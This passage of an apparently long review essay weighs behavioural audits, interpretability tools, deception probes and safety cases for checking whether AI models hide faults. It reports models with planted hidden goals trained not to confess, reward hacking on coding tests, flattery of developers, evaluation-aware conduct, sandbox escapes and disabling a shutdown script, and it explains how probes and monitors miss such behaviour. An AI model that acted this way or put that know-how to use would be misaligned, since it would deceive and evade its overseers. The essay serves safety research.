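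The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it named ten possible faults, and the audit succeeded if at least one was right.

| Extra tool | What it uses | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Inputs and outputs | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | Inputs and outputs | 58.0% |
| Have it write the user's messages, with a helper model | Inputs and outputs | 53.2% |
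| Choose the first words of its reply, with a helper model | Inputs and outputs | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | Inputs and outputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from an earlier automated audit | Inputs and outputs | 30.9% |
| Steer its activations towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Its effect was larger than that of any white-box tool.

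The white-box tools included two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens translates activations from the middle of a model into likely next words, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These tools helped most on models that had learned their fault from documents and had only imitated replies without confessions, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference when the fault came from demonstrations. When training had penalised confessions, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone.

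How well text completion worked also depended on how the model was trained. It found the fault in more than 80% of audits when the model had learned it from documents, which are plain text. On the hardest models, which had learned the fault from demonstrations and been penalized for confessing, all the tools together averaged a 22.2% success rate. No tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

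With rates like these, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and the auditor never reports a fault in a sound model. If audits find 58% of faults, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 4.5%. If they find 22%, the probability falls only to about 8%. AuditBench also doesn't measure the false-positive rate, because every model has a planted fault and the agent always names ten candidates.

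### Good evidence that does not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that did well on their own often failed to improve the agent's audits. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

The agent sometimes hardly used the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. When the agent could choose the first words of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

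Other tools misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the agent then used its budget investigating them.

The agent could also draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. But the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

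In some cases a tool made a large difference. One of the document-trained models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 audits by chat alone and in eight with an autoencoder. The autoencoder's features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. Other tools did better. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 audits, and two of the black-box tools with a helper model succeeded in 15.

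Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped find this fault. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the fault in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on the method used to plant it.

These results therefore measure the combined performance of an auditor and a tool. A more capable agent might make better use of the same autoencoder, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. But for a developer deciding how to audit a model now, the combined result is the relevant one.

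### When a model explains itself

A white-box tool can also look useful because the auditor never asked the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to rule this out. They trained 720 small models, each with its own hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. Each model saw ten facts, but its rule used only one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts, and a third learned no explanation.

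The auditor, again an AI system, saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly with different kinds of extra information.

| Extra information | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
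| Ordinary gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true but was counterproductive when they were false. RelP, the gradient method that did well at finding circuits of neurons, helped in all three groups. Autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing did not reliably help in any of them.

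Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what the tools measure. For the car models, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained an additional 55.5% of the variation in RelP's scores, but only an additional 2.3% for the logit lens. The logit lens's scores mostly reflected which fact was being scored, whether or not the model's decision depended on it.

They also proved a limit on how much any white-box tool can improve an auditor's accuracy. Let I be the information, in natural units, that the tool's output gives about the model's decision beyond what the auditor already knows. The tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(I/2). If the model's own explanation already determines the decision, I is zero and the tool cannot help.

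A simple program with no access to activations did almost as well as RelP, scoring 78.5% on models with false explanations, compared with 78.7% for RelP. The program considered only decision trees, the kind of rule the researchers had planted, and took a vote among those that fitted the ten examples. Hand-specified knowledge of the fault's form was therefore about as useful as mechanistic evidence. Real auditors rarely know the form in advance, which is a reason to want tools like RelP. But the hidden rules were far simpler than a deceptive objective would be, and every method was right only 57% to 61% of the time on rules that used four facts.

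### Probes for deception

Auditors in these experiments do not know what fault they are looking for. An auditor who can name the fault and collect examples of it can train a probe instead. Seth and Sankarapu report results from a 2025 study of linear probes for strategic deception. In realistic scenarios where a model concealed something, the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, where 1 is a perfect score. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%.

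Whether this is good enough depends on how common deception is. Suppose a model gives a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 95%:

- true alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is then genuine. The false-positive rate would have to be about one in 10,500 for half the alarms to be genuine.

The number of alarms does not show whether there is any deception either. A completely honest model would set off about 10,000 alarms, and that figure would typically vary by about 100 by chance, so the 95 true alarms would be too few to stand out from this variation. The probe is still useful for choosing what to read, because it narrows a million responses to about 10,000 that contain nearly all the deceptive ones. Somebody then has to check those responses by other means.

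A detector can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at low false-positive rates, because AUROC averages performance over all alarm thresholds. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. The false-positive rates are per turn, and an agent's run contains many turns. If false alarms on different turns are independent, a harmless run of 20 turns has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm at the 1% setting.

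The agents in that test were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The result is evidence about what the transcripts contain, not about how Gemini produced them. Outside auditors can use such a probe without a commercial model's activations, which they often cannot get, but it cannot catch deception that leaves no trace in the transcript.

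Other studies show how much probes depend on the model and the training examples. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes' accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for models with more than seven billion, and over 90% for versions of the larger models trained to reason. The researchers repeatedly removed the direction a probe had used and trained another probe, and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that carried information about deception.

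*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes scored near-perfectly on clean data, but their scores fell sharply when the writing style changed. Training on varied styles restored the AUROC to about 0.98, even for styles the probe had not seen. A single direction reached only 0.61 to 0.80, and probes trained on one subject did not transfer well to others. These results make it unlikely that models have one general signal for deception that a probe can read. Developers would have to test a probe on the kinds of deception and styles of text they expect in use.

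### Whether planted faults are realistic

Developers care about faults that arise in ordinary training, so the value of all these comparisons depends on how closely planted faults resemble those faults. Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave traces in the activations that make the fault unusually easy to find.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects how easily white-box tools find a planted quirk. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion parameters, and adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks were still much easier to find with some training methods than with others, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk and the model.

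One method altered the data in a normal stage of the model's training instead of adding a stage afterwards. This is closer to how a fault might arise by accident, and it often produced the quirks that were hardest to find. Quirks were also hard to find in models that learned them by imitating another altered model's outputs. Activation oracles led to the right answer for 41.1% of the directly trained models on average, but only 16.3% of the models trained by imitation.

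The strongest results also required comparing the model with a version from before the quirk was planted, which auditors of a commercial model may not have. The tested models were very small and had trivial quirks, so the percentages may not carry over to large models with serious faults.

Planting a fault can also damage the model and so make the fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that they had lost some of their ability to chat and that their reasoning looked unnatural. They planted the same rules again with a gentler method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most general ability, so its poor results in Pando may be partly due to damaged models.

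Wang and colleagues then planted medical biases, such as a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients, in an eight-billion-parameter model. An AI agent audited 163 versions of the model. Honesty steering, autoencoder features and the Jacobian lens all helped the agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding an age bias. Audits by chat alone succeeded more often when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79). As in Pando, whether white-box tools are worth using depends heavily on how openly the model explains itself.

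Training a model not to confess probably makes its fault harder to find than an accidental one, which the model may have no tendency to hide. Planted faults can therefore make a tool look better or worse than it would on accidental ones, and nobody knows which effect is larger for any particular tool. A ranking of tools from one set of models is weak evidence of how the tools would perform on a new commercial model. The finding that autoencoders and the logit lens add little has somewhat more support, since it appears in both AuditBench and Pando, though the medical biases show that there are exceptions.

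### Faults that nobody planted

Sheshadri and colleagues accidentally trained some of their models to continue past the end of a reply and write the user's next message. A language model flagged this fault while scanning 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned behaviour, and the researchers traced it to an error in their training data. On a small set of test prompts, the worst-affected model wrote the user's next message in 66.3% of its responses. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the model, the rate fell to 0.6%, and they repeated all their experiments with the corrected models. Behavioural evidence was enough to find this fault because it was plainly visible in the output.

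Mechanistic evidence has been more useful where the output looked normal. Seth and Sankarapu describe a study of reasoning models in which a probe tracked the intention to refuse a harmful request. The signal fell sharply partway through the reasoning, before the model began its answer. A test would show the harmful answer but not that the model had been on course to refuse. With that information, developers know where to look for a remedy.

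Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, showed misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests only after researchers subtracted the direction associated with evaluation awareness from its activations. The intervention revealed a weakness in the tests as well as in the model. The researchers needed access to the activations to intervene and behavioural tests to measure the effect.

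## Does safety require an explanation of the mechanism?

Behavioural audits miss many planted faults, so some researchers think nobody can vouch for a model's safety without evidence of how it works. Others reply that this evidence cannot establish that a model is safe either, or that people trust surgeons and medicines without evidence of how they work.

### The argument from hidden properties

The main argument for looking inside has two premises and a conclusion:

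1. A model that hides a dangerous property during tests can leave the same record as a model that lacks it.
2. A model's internal computation is harder to disguise than its output.
3. Therefore, only evidence from inside the model can establish that the property is absent.

Good evidence supports the first premise. It follows from the theorem about models that behave identically wherever testers look, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case. The researchers altered Llama 3 to follow one policy when it detected signs of an evaluation and another otherwise. Standard black-box audits could not distinguish it from an aligned model.

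A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test poses a different problem from limited test coverage, because more testing does not help against it. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Those users tried things that the testers had not, so more testing would have helped.

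Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a well-known plea for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but shouldn't be relied on. He wants a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. At present people discover a jailbreak only by trying it, and he hopes that looking inside models would let developers block jailbreaks systematically.

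In April 2025, Amodei expected interpretability to reach this point within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. His claim is weaker than the conclusion of the argument above. A scan that finds most problems does not prove that a model has none, and he describes interpretability as one of several ways to reduce risk.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

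In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook make a philosophical case for interpretability that does not depend on the possibility of deception. Nobody can test every input, so a safety claim has to cover untested situations. They argue that people can anticipate behaviour in those situations only if they know how the system works as a whole, including what each part does and how the parts work together. Most explanation tools explain one decision at a time, and Kästner and Crook think that no number of these explanations adds up to this knowledge.

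One example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and lets people predict similar ones. An airport weapons scanner with the same weakness would be dangerous.

The example supports a weaker claim than theirs. Testers who know about the neurons know what to try, but one labelled apple can show the fault to someone who has never heard of them. Researchers also needed to understand only one kind of neuron, not the whole of CLIP.

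Kästner and Crook's most detailed example is also a partial explanation. Chris Olah and colleagues studied a circuit that detects curves in an image classifier. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but they could describe it in a few sentences. One of them then set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is strong evidence that they had understood curve detection. But their explanation does not extend past the first five layers, so it cannot be used to predict how the classifier would label an unfamiliar object.

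Researchers can also predict how a model will behave in new conditions without examining the network's internals. Google DeepMind's researchers, for example, correctly predicted from Gemini's written reasoning that a clearer prompt would stop it from disabling a shutdown script. Kästner and Crook call mechanistic research a complement to testing and accept that it will not precisely predict what a model does in society. Their claim is most plausible for conditions so unfamiliar that a model's earlier behaviour does not help predict what it will do.

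### What the history of bridges shows

In engineering, understanding seems to have worked better than trial and error. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

The factor is only a rough guide, since the two figures come from different sources and measure slightly different things. A bridge finished in 1878 had only two years in which to collapse before the decade ended. Materials, inspection and building codes also improved over the same period, so theory was not the only cause, though it would be surprising if it had contributed little.

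Bridge theory is hand-specified knowledge that guides design. It let engineers calculate the forces in a bridge before they built it and choose designs for which the calculation worked. Interpretability instead studies a structure that training has already produced. A closer counterpart to bridge theory would be a theory of how networks generalise from their training data. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that such a theory might let people extend test results to new conditions.

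Bridge theory also relies on tests, because engineers learn the strength of steel by breaking samples. The theory deals with beams and loads and doesn't require an account of individual atoms. Steel is equally strong whether or not an inspector is present, so the history of bridges has no bearing on properties that stay hidden during inspection.

Dalrymple and colleagues instead use the comparison with bridges to argue that developers should provide quantitative safety cases, based on tests, theory or both. The comparison supports this well, because to reach very low failure rates, people usually need some way of calculating what will happen under loads they have not tried.

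*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a similar point. It criticises Google DeepMind for relying almost entirely on behavioural tests to argue that a model could not scheme, without explaining why those tests were enough. Traditional safety engineering would also draw on formal analysis, operating experience, the reasons for the design and independent assessment. Most of these do not require an explanation of the mechanism.

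### Whether internals are harder to disguise

The second premise of the argument from hidden properties is plausible. Graders reward a model for what it writes, so training pushes its output towards whatever looks acceptable, but ordinarily nobody rewards the model for having activations that look acceptable. This would explain why steering Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations exposed misaligned behaviour that ordinary tests had missed.

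The advantage lasts only as long as developers do not use the model's internals as a training target. If they train a model not to trigger a deception probe, it may learn to deceive in a way the probe does not detect. Amodei therefore compares interpretability to a test set, which developers must keep out of training. He also warns against consulting it too often during development, because every change developers make in response passes some information to the model about what the interpretability methods detect.

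Repeated scans can do harm even if no model learns anything from them. Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive models, and a developer whose training method always produces deceptive models retrains until one passes, then releases it. If the detector's misses are independent, the chance that a deceptive model passes within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, raises the further possibility that a very capable model could learn to arrange its computation so that particular tools cannot read it. He agrees that this may be harder than faking output. The premise therefore holds for a given tool only if neither training nor selection has favored computation that the tool cannot read. It is less secure for models that know how researchers examine them.

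### Whether interpretability can establish absence

Nanda used to accept the argument from hidden properties but rejected it in 2025. He thinks it applies a strict standard to behavioural tests but not to interpretability. To prove that a model contains no circuit for deception, researchers would have to know that they had not overlooked one. But their tools leave part of every activation unexplained, and Nanda suspects that models contain a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases alongside tidier structures. He asks whether it would be enough to understand 99% of a model, or 99.99%.

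Amodei's own figures show how far away this was when he wrote. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the catalogue covers at most about 3% of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a feature for deception, and that this feature is equally likely to be any one of the billion. Searching the catalogue and finding nothing would lower that chance only to about 9.7%. A feature with a large effect on the model may be easier to find than most. However, in the experiments with artificial features, autoencoders mainly missed the rare ones.

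If developers could explain 99.9% of a model, they could in principle use the explanation as the model and leave out the remainder, where a deceptive circuit might be. This is not feasible for a chat assistant, because the explained parts could not perform its tasks. Even if every feature in a replacement network had a harmless label, the exact strengths of those features could carry information that is not in the labels.

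Nanda concludes that neither approach is likely to make safeguards highly reliable for superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people). By "highly reliable" he means about a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He allows that large numbers of AI researchers might find something better. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, since one clear finding can do that. He also values it as a layer of defence because its errors differ from those of behavioural tests.

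Neel Nanda appears to have kept this view. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an online post about his interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes him as seeing no "realistic world" in which people understand models well enough to offer "robust guarantees". According to the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda's team announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* at the end of 2025, which also fits this view.

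Nanda's objection defeats the conclusion as it stands. The failure of behavioural evidence does not make internal evidence adequate, and possibly nothing can establish absence. Seth and Sankarapu, who defend the need for mechanistic evidence, accept this, calling interpretability "necessary but not yet sufficient". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also argues only that interpretation could be a richer kind of evaluation if people could trust it.

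Even calling access to a model's internals "necessary" is slightly too strong, because the theorem about indistinguishable models stops applying when any one of its assumptions fails. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* calls such access the most natural way to make an assumption fail, but there are others. For example, if testers could remove every cue that distinguishes a test from real use, a model could not limit its bad behaviour to real use, although testers might still miss that behaviour if it were rare.

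### Whether a complex system has a short explanation

Some critics doubt that the kind of explanation the argument calls for exists. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that large networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions together produce behaviour that no small part shows on its own. Similarly, meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing individual molecules, and psychologists explain decisions without tracing individual neurons.

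The essay also argues from size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, a billionth as much. If an explanation that short captured what the model can do, developers could presumably build a far smaller model with the same abilities.

This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does. It is weaker against an explanation of one property, as the few sentences about 50,000 curve-detecting parameters show. Kästner and Crook add that the same patterns recur throughout a network, so researchers do not have to examine every parameter. The objection does not apply to the Alignment Research Center's explanations, because no person has to read them.

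Defenders also point to researchers' access to networks. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* observes that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Kästner and Crook note that researchers can repeat any experiment on a network exactly, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. But access does not guarantee a short explanation. Researchers can inspect a computer simulation of the weather just as fully, yet they cannot predict its storms from a one-paragraph description. People also designed only a network's architecture and training, and the weights that training produces are the part that is hard to explain.

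The essay's most important point for safety is that any short account simplifies, mostly by leaving out the unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer. Dangerous failures often occur on these inputs, so an explanation could describe a model correctly on 99% of inputs and omit the 1% that an auditor most needs to know about.

AI Frontiers also cites interpretability's track record. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers took months to find the components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. The essay describes the returns from a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent". Later work on evaluation awareness and on circuits made of neurons shows that this verdict is too harsh.

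The essay instead recommends representation engineering, which means finding patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or suppressing them, for example to make a model more honest. Because these patterns are also internal, the essay still relies on mechanistic evidence even though it rejects the search for detailed mechanisms. The argument from hidden properties gives people a reason to look inside a model, but it doesn't show that they need to explain how the model works, because they can look inside with a probe or a steering experiment without such an explanation.

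### The charge of a double standard

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, a position paper, gives a different argument against requiring an explanation of the mechanism. Surgeons and pilots qualify by showing what they can do, without having their brains scanned. Doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without fully understanding how these drugs work. According to the paper, asking more of AI reflects a belief in human exceptionalism, and interpretability methods should instead be compared on how well they predict behaviour.

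The paper's pilot study compared a linear probe with behavioural features as ways of predicting what a small Gemma model would do. It graded predictions by Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. On data unlike the training data, the probe scored 0.501, no better than chance, while the behavioural features scored 0.104. This is a reason not to assume that internal evidence generalises better, although it comes from one probe on one model.

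The comparison with people and medicines fails in several places. A medical examiner who tests a surgeon already knows a great deal about people in general. Because the surgeon's brain resembles billions of others, the examiner can expect someone who is careful and kind in familiar settings to be much the same in slightly different ones. Nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of model. The paper responds that brains and language models are alike in important ways, citing a correlation of 0.79 between them in work on next-word prediction, but this similarity concerns language processing and is not evidence about motives.

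Doctors have used lithium for more than 70 years, and its effects do not change every few months, as an AI system's behaviour can with a new release. A drug also cannot recognise a clinical trial, whereas people can recognise a test, and a dishonest candidate may pass a job interview. Tests are thus weak evidence about hidden motives, so hospitals and banks also check references, audit accounts and require a second signature.

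Copies of one model are also more likely to be untrustworthy together. Suppose a hospital system employs 1,000 doctors, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of being untrustworthy. On average one of them is, and the chance that all of them are is practically zero. If the system instead uses 1,000 copies of one model with the same one in 1,000 chance, the average is still one, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that all the copies are untrustworthy at once, leaving no trustworthy colleague to notice the problem.

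Behavioural evidence can be stronger for AI systems than for people, because testers can run a model through the same situation 10,000 times while changing one word, and a surgeon would not accept such repetitive testing. It is also consistent to ask for evidence about the internal workings of AI systems but not of people, because researchers can record every activation in a network but cannot record every neuron in a brain.

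The double-standard argument therefore succeeds against anyone who demands a complete explanation of the mechanism before using AI at all. Lithium and anaesthetics show that partial knowledge, together with a long record and close monitoring, can justify use. But the comparison does not rebut the argument that an AI system may have hidden properties, because a drug like lithium cannot conceal anything from the people monitoring it.

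### Requiring developers to show understanding

Evan Hubinger takes a middle position in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He worries that checking a finished model for deception may be harder than training an honest model in the first place, because the evaluator must catch a capable model that is trying to escape detection. If a model counted as safe once it passed a behavioural audit, developers would have little reason to do more.

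He would therefore evaluate the developers, who would have to show that they understand what kind of model they have and why training produced it, well enough to catch dangerous failures. They could use any method, including an account of the training process, and he says he is not asking for a standard based on mechanistic interpretability. The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable, and behavioural tests would continue alongside it.

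The difficulty is to decide what would demonstrate such understanding. Hubinger considers several candidates and finds a flaw in each:

- **Predicting the model's behaviour.** A developer could train a similar model and watch what it does, without understanding either. The prediction that matters may also be untestable, because a deceptive model could wait for a cue that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number.
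- **Causal scrubbing.** This method tests an explanation by replacing whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking that the behaviour survives. An explanation that calls the whole model relevant passes automatically.
- **Auditing games.** These measure how good the tools are at telling models apart, and not how well anyone understands a particular model.

In later comments, he adds that the standard should concern the worst case. If developers show only that they understand a model on typical inputs, their evidence has the same weakness as ordinary tests. He also suggests asking them to explain every failure after it happens, which would be demanding but would come too late for an irreversible failure.

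He also suggests asking developers to remove a fault solely by deleting training examples. Success would show that they know what the model learned from which examples. He concedes that retraining a large model for this would cost too much. The accidental fault in AuditBench comes close to an example, because the researchers almost eliminated it by correcting their training data, without explaining the circuit behind it.

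Hubinger's proposal does not assume that interpretability will succeed, but Nanda's objection still applies, because any demonstration of understanding can omit the part that matters. Hubinger also doubted in 2023 that anyone understood any model well enough to meet his standard. His proposal does make clear that the missing piece is a test of understanding. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question when mechanistic understanding is necessary, and they warn that partial understanding can create false confidence.

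### Which claims need internal evidence

The answer depends on what a developer claims. Seth and Sankarapu regard behavioural evidence as enough to establish limits on bias or show that a capability is present, but not enough to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. Their division is sound but should include two more kinds of claim.

| Claim | What can support it | Is an explanation of the mechanism necessary? |
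|---|---|---|
| Average bias is below a stated limit | Random tests on a known population | No |
| The model can do something dangerous | One demonstration | No |
| The model cannot do it | Tests after training the model to try | No |
| Outputs always obey a formal rule | A proof, or a check on each output | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | Internal evidence together with tests, neither yet adequate | Perhaps |

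It is easier to test whether a model lacks a capability than whether it lacks an objective. According to Hubinger, training a model directly on a task penalises poor performance, which makes it difficult for the model to hide an ability. But a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims already scores well, so training does not push it to change. Testers need permission to train the model, but they do not need to understand how it works. The test still cannot prove that a capability is absent, because training might fail to bring out everything the model can do.

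A formal rule is another exception, because a proof or a check on each output doesn't require understanding the model or trusting its motives. If a translated program has a proof of correctness, the first premise is true but doesn't matter, since nobody relies on the translator's good intentions.

The argument from hidden properties is strongest where people cannot check the output and have to trust the model's aims, as with an agent that works for days on open-ended tasks. In such cases the first premise holds fully, and the second holds as long as nobody has trained or selected models against the tools. Together the premises show that developers who rely on behaviour alone are ignoring relevant evidence, but not that an agent is safe if it passes an internal inspection.

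## How are different kinds of evidence combined in practice?

Neither tests nor internal inspections can show that an agent is safe, so developers combine them and also limit what the agent can reach. They increasingly present this combination as a safety case. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the idea is that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to older safety-critical industries.

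### Claims, arguments and evidence

The claim in a safety case is that a particular system is safe to a specified degree in a specified use. The evidence can be test results, proofs, measurements or records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones that people can support one at a time.

Suppose a company wants its programmers to use an AI coding agent, but worries that the agent will send private code to outsiders. The company claims that the agent will leak code in at most one task in 10,000. A leak occurs only if the agent tries to send the code and a monitor fails to stop it. The monitor is a probe that reads the agent's activations before each outgoing message and blocks messages that look like leaks.

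| Step | Statement | Support | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent tries to leak code in at most one task in 1,000 | No attempts in 3,000 randomly chosen tasks | Tests |
| 2 | The monitor misses at most 10% of attempts | It caught all 29 staged attempts | Internals |
| 3 | Every outgoing message passes through the monitor | The design of the network | A written assumption |
| 4 | Tasks and attempts in use resemble those in steps 1 and 2 | A description of the intended use | A written assumption |

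Multiplying the limits in steps 1 and 2 gives 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Each limit has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. If reviewers also estimate a 5% chance that some route bypasses the monitor, the minimum confidence drops to 85%. At 100,000 tasks a year, a rate of one in 10,000 would still allow ten leaks a year, and the company has to decide whether it can accept that many.

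Step 2 uses mechanistic evidence, but the company knows how well the probe works only from testing it. Most internal evidence in a safety case depends on behavioural evidence in this way.

Step 4 is the weakest. If the agent recognises tests and holds back, it might try to leak code in one task in 50 during real use, which raises the limit to one leak in 500 tasks. The staged attempts may also be misleading, because researchers probably told the agent to leak code, and an agent that does so on its own initiative may have different activations. Both limits would then be wrong for related reasons.

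### When two checks miss the same faults

The value of a second check depends on how it performs on the faults that the first one missed:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checks each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%, because the second misses 10% of the faults that got past the first. If the second check instead misses 80% of those faults, together they miss 8%, which is only slightly better than one check alone. The last column below applies when one model in ten has a fault and neither check flags a sound model.

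| Second check's miss rate on faults the first missed | Both miss | Chance of a fault after both checks pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.55% |
| 80% | 8% | 0.88% |
| 100% | 10% | 1.10% |

Each check's own miss rate is the same in every row, so those rates aren't enough to determine which row applies. Researchers have to run both checks on the same faulty models and count how many both miss. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 300 faulty models, with none missed by both checks, to show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 1%. AuditBench has only 56 models, with 14 different faults.

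Adding checks also adds false alarms. If two checks each wrongly flag 1% of sound models and a flag from either blocks a release, developers hold back about 2% of sound models when the errors are independent. If they instead blocked a release only when both checks flagged the model, 19% of faults would get through.

Behavioural and mechanistic checks can fail together because they often use the same inputs. A probe reads only the activations that the model produces on the prompts it receives, so if a fault appears only after a particular phrase and no prompt contains that phrase, both checks will miss it. The checks may also share labels. Developers who train a probe on a grader's verdicts pass the grader's mistakes on to the probe.

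Evaluation awareness is another danger, because a model that detects it is being tested and behaves well as a result may have no deceptive plan for a probe to find during that test. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes both the behavioural test and the probe, the faults that remain will mostly be ones that both miss.

Developers can make it less likely that checks will fail together by choosing ones that depend on different things. They can run probes during real use as well as in tests, or suppress the model's representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Searching the training data and restricting the model, for example by cutting off its internet access, do not depend on how the model behaves in a test. Such restrictions can also limit the harm from undetected faults.

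### What Anthropic's conclusions rest on

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research. The outside testers were the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do.

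One behavioural test placed the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox (a closed computing environment) that had been deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But the new models' outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. The improvement may reflect safer behaviour in general, better recognition of tests, or both, and Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

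Anthropic used internal evidence to investigate this problem. Cheema reports that the white-box review described earlier linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. This finding is a reason to rely less on the test results, but it does not show what the model would have done if it had not recognized the test.

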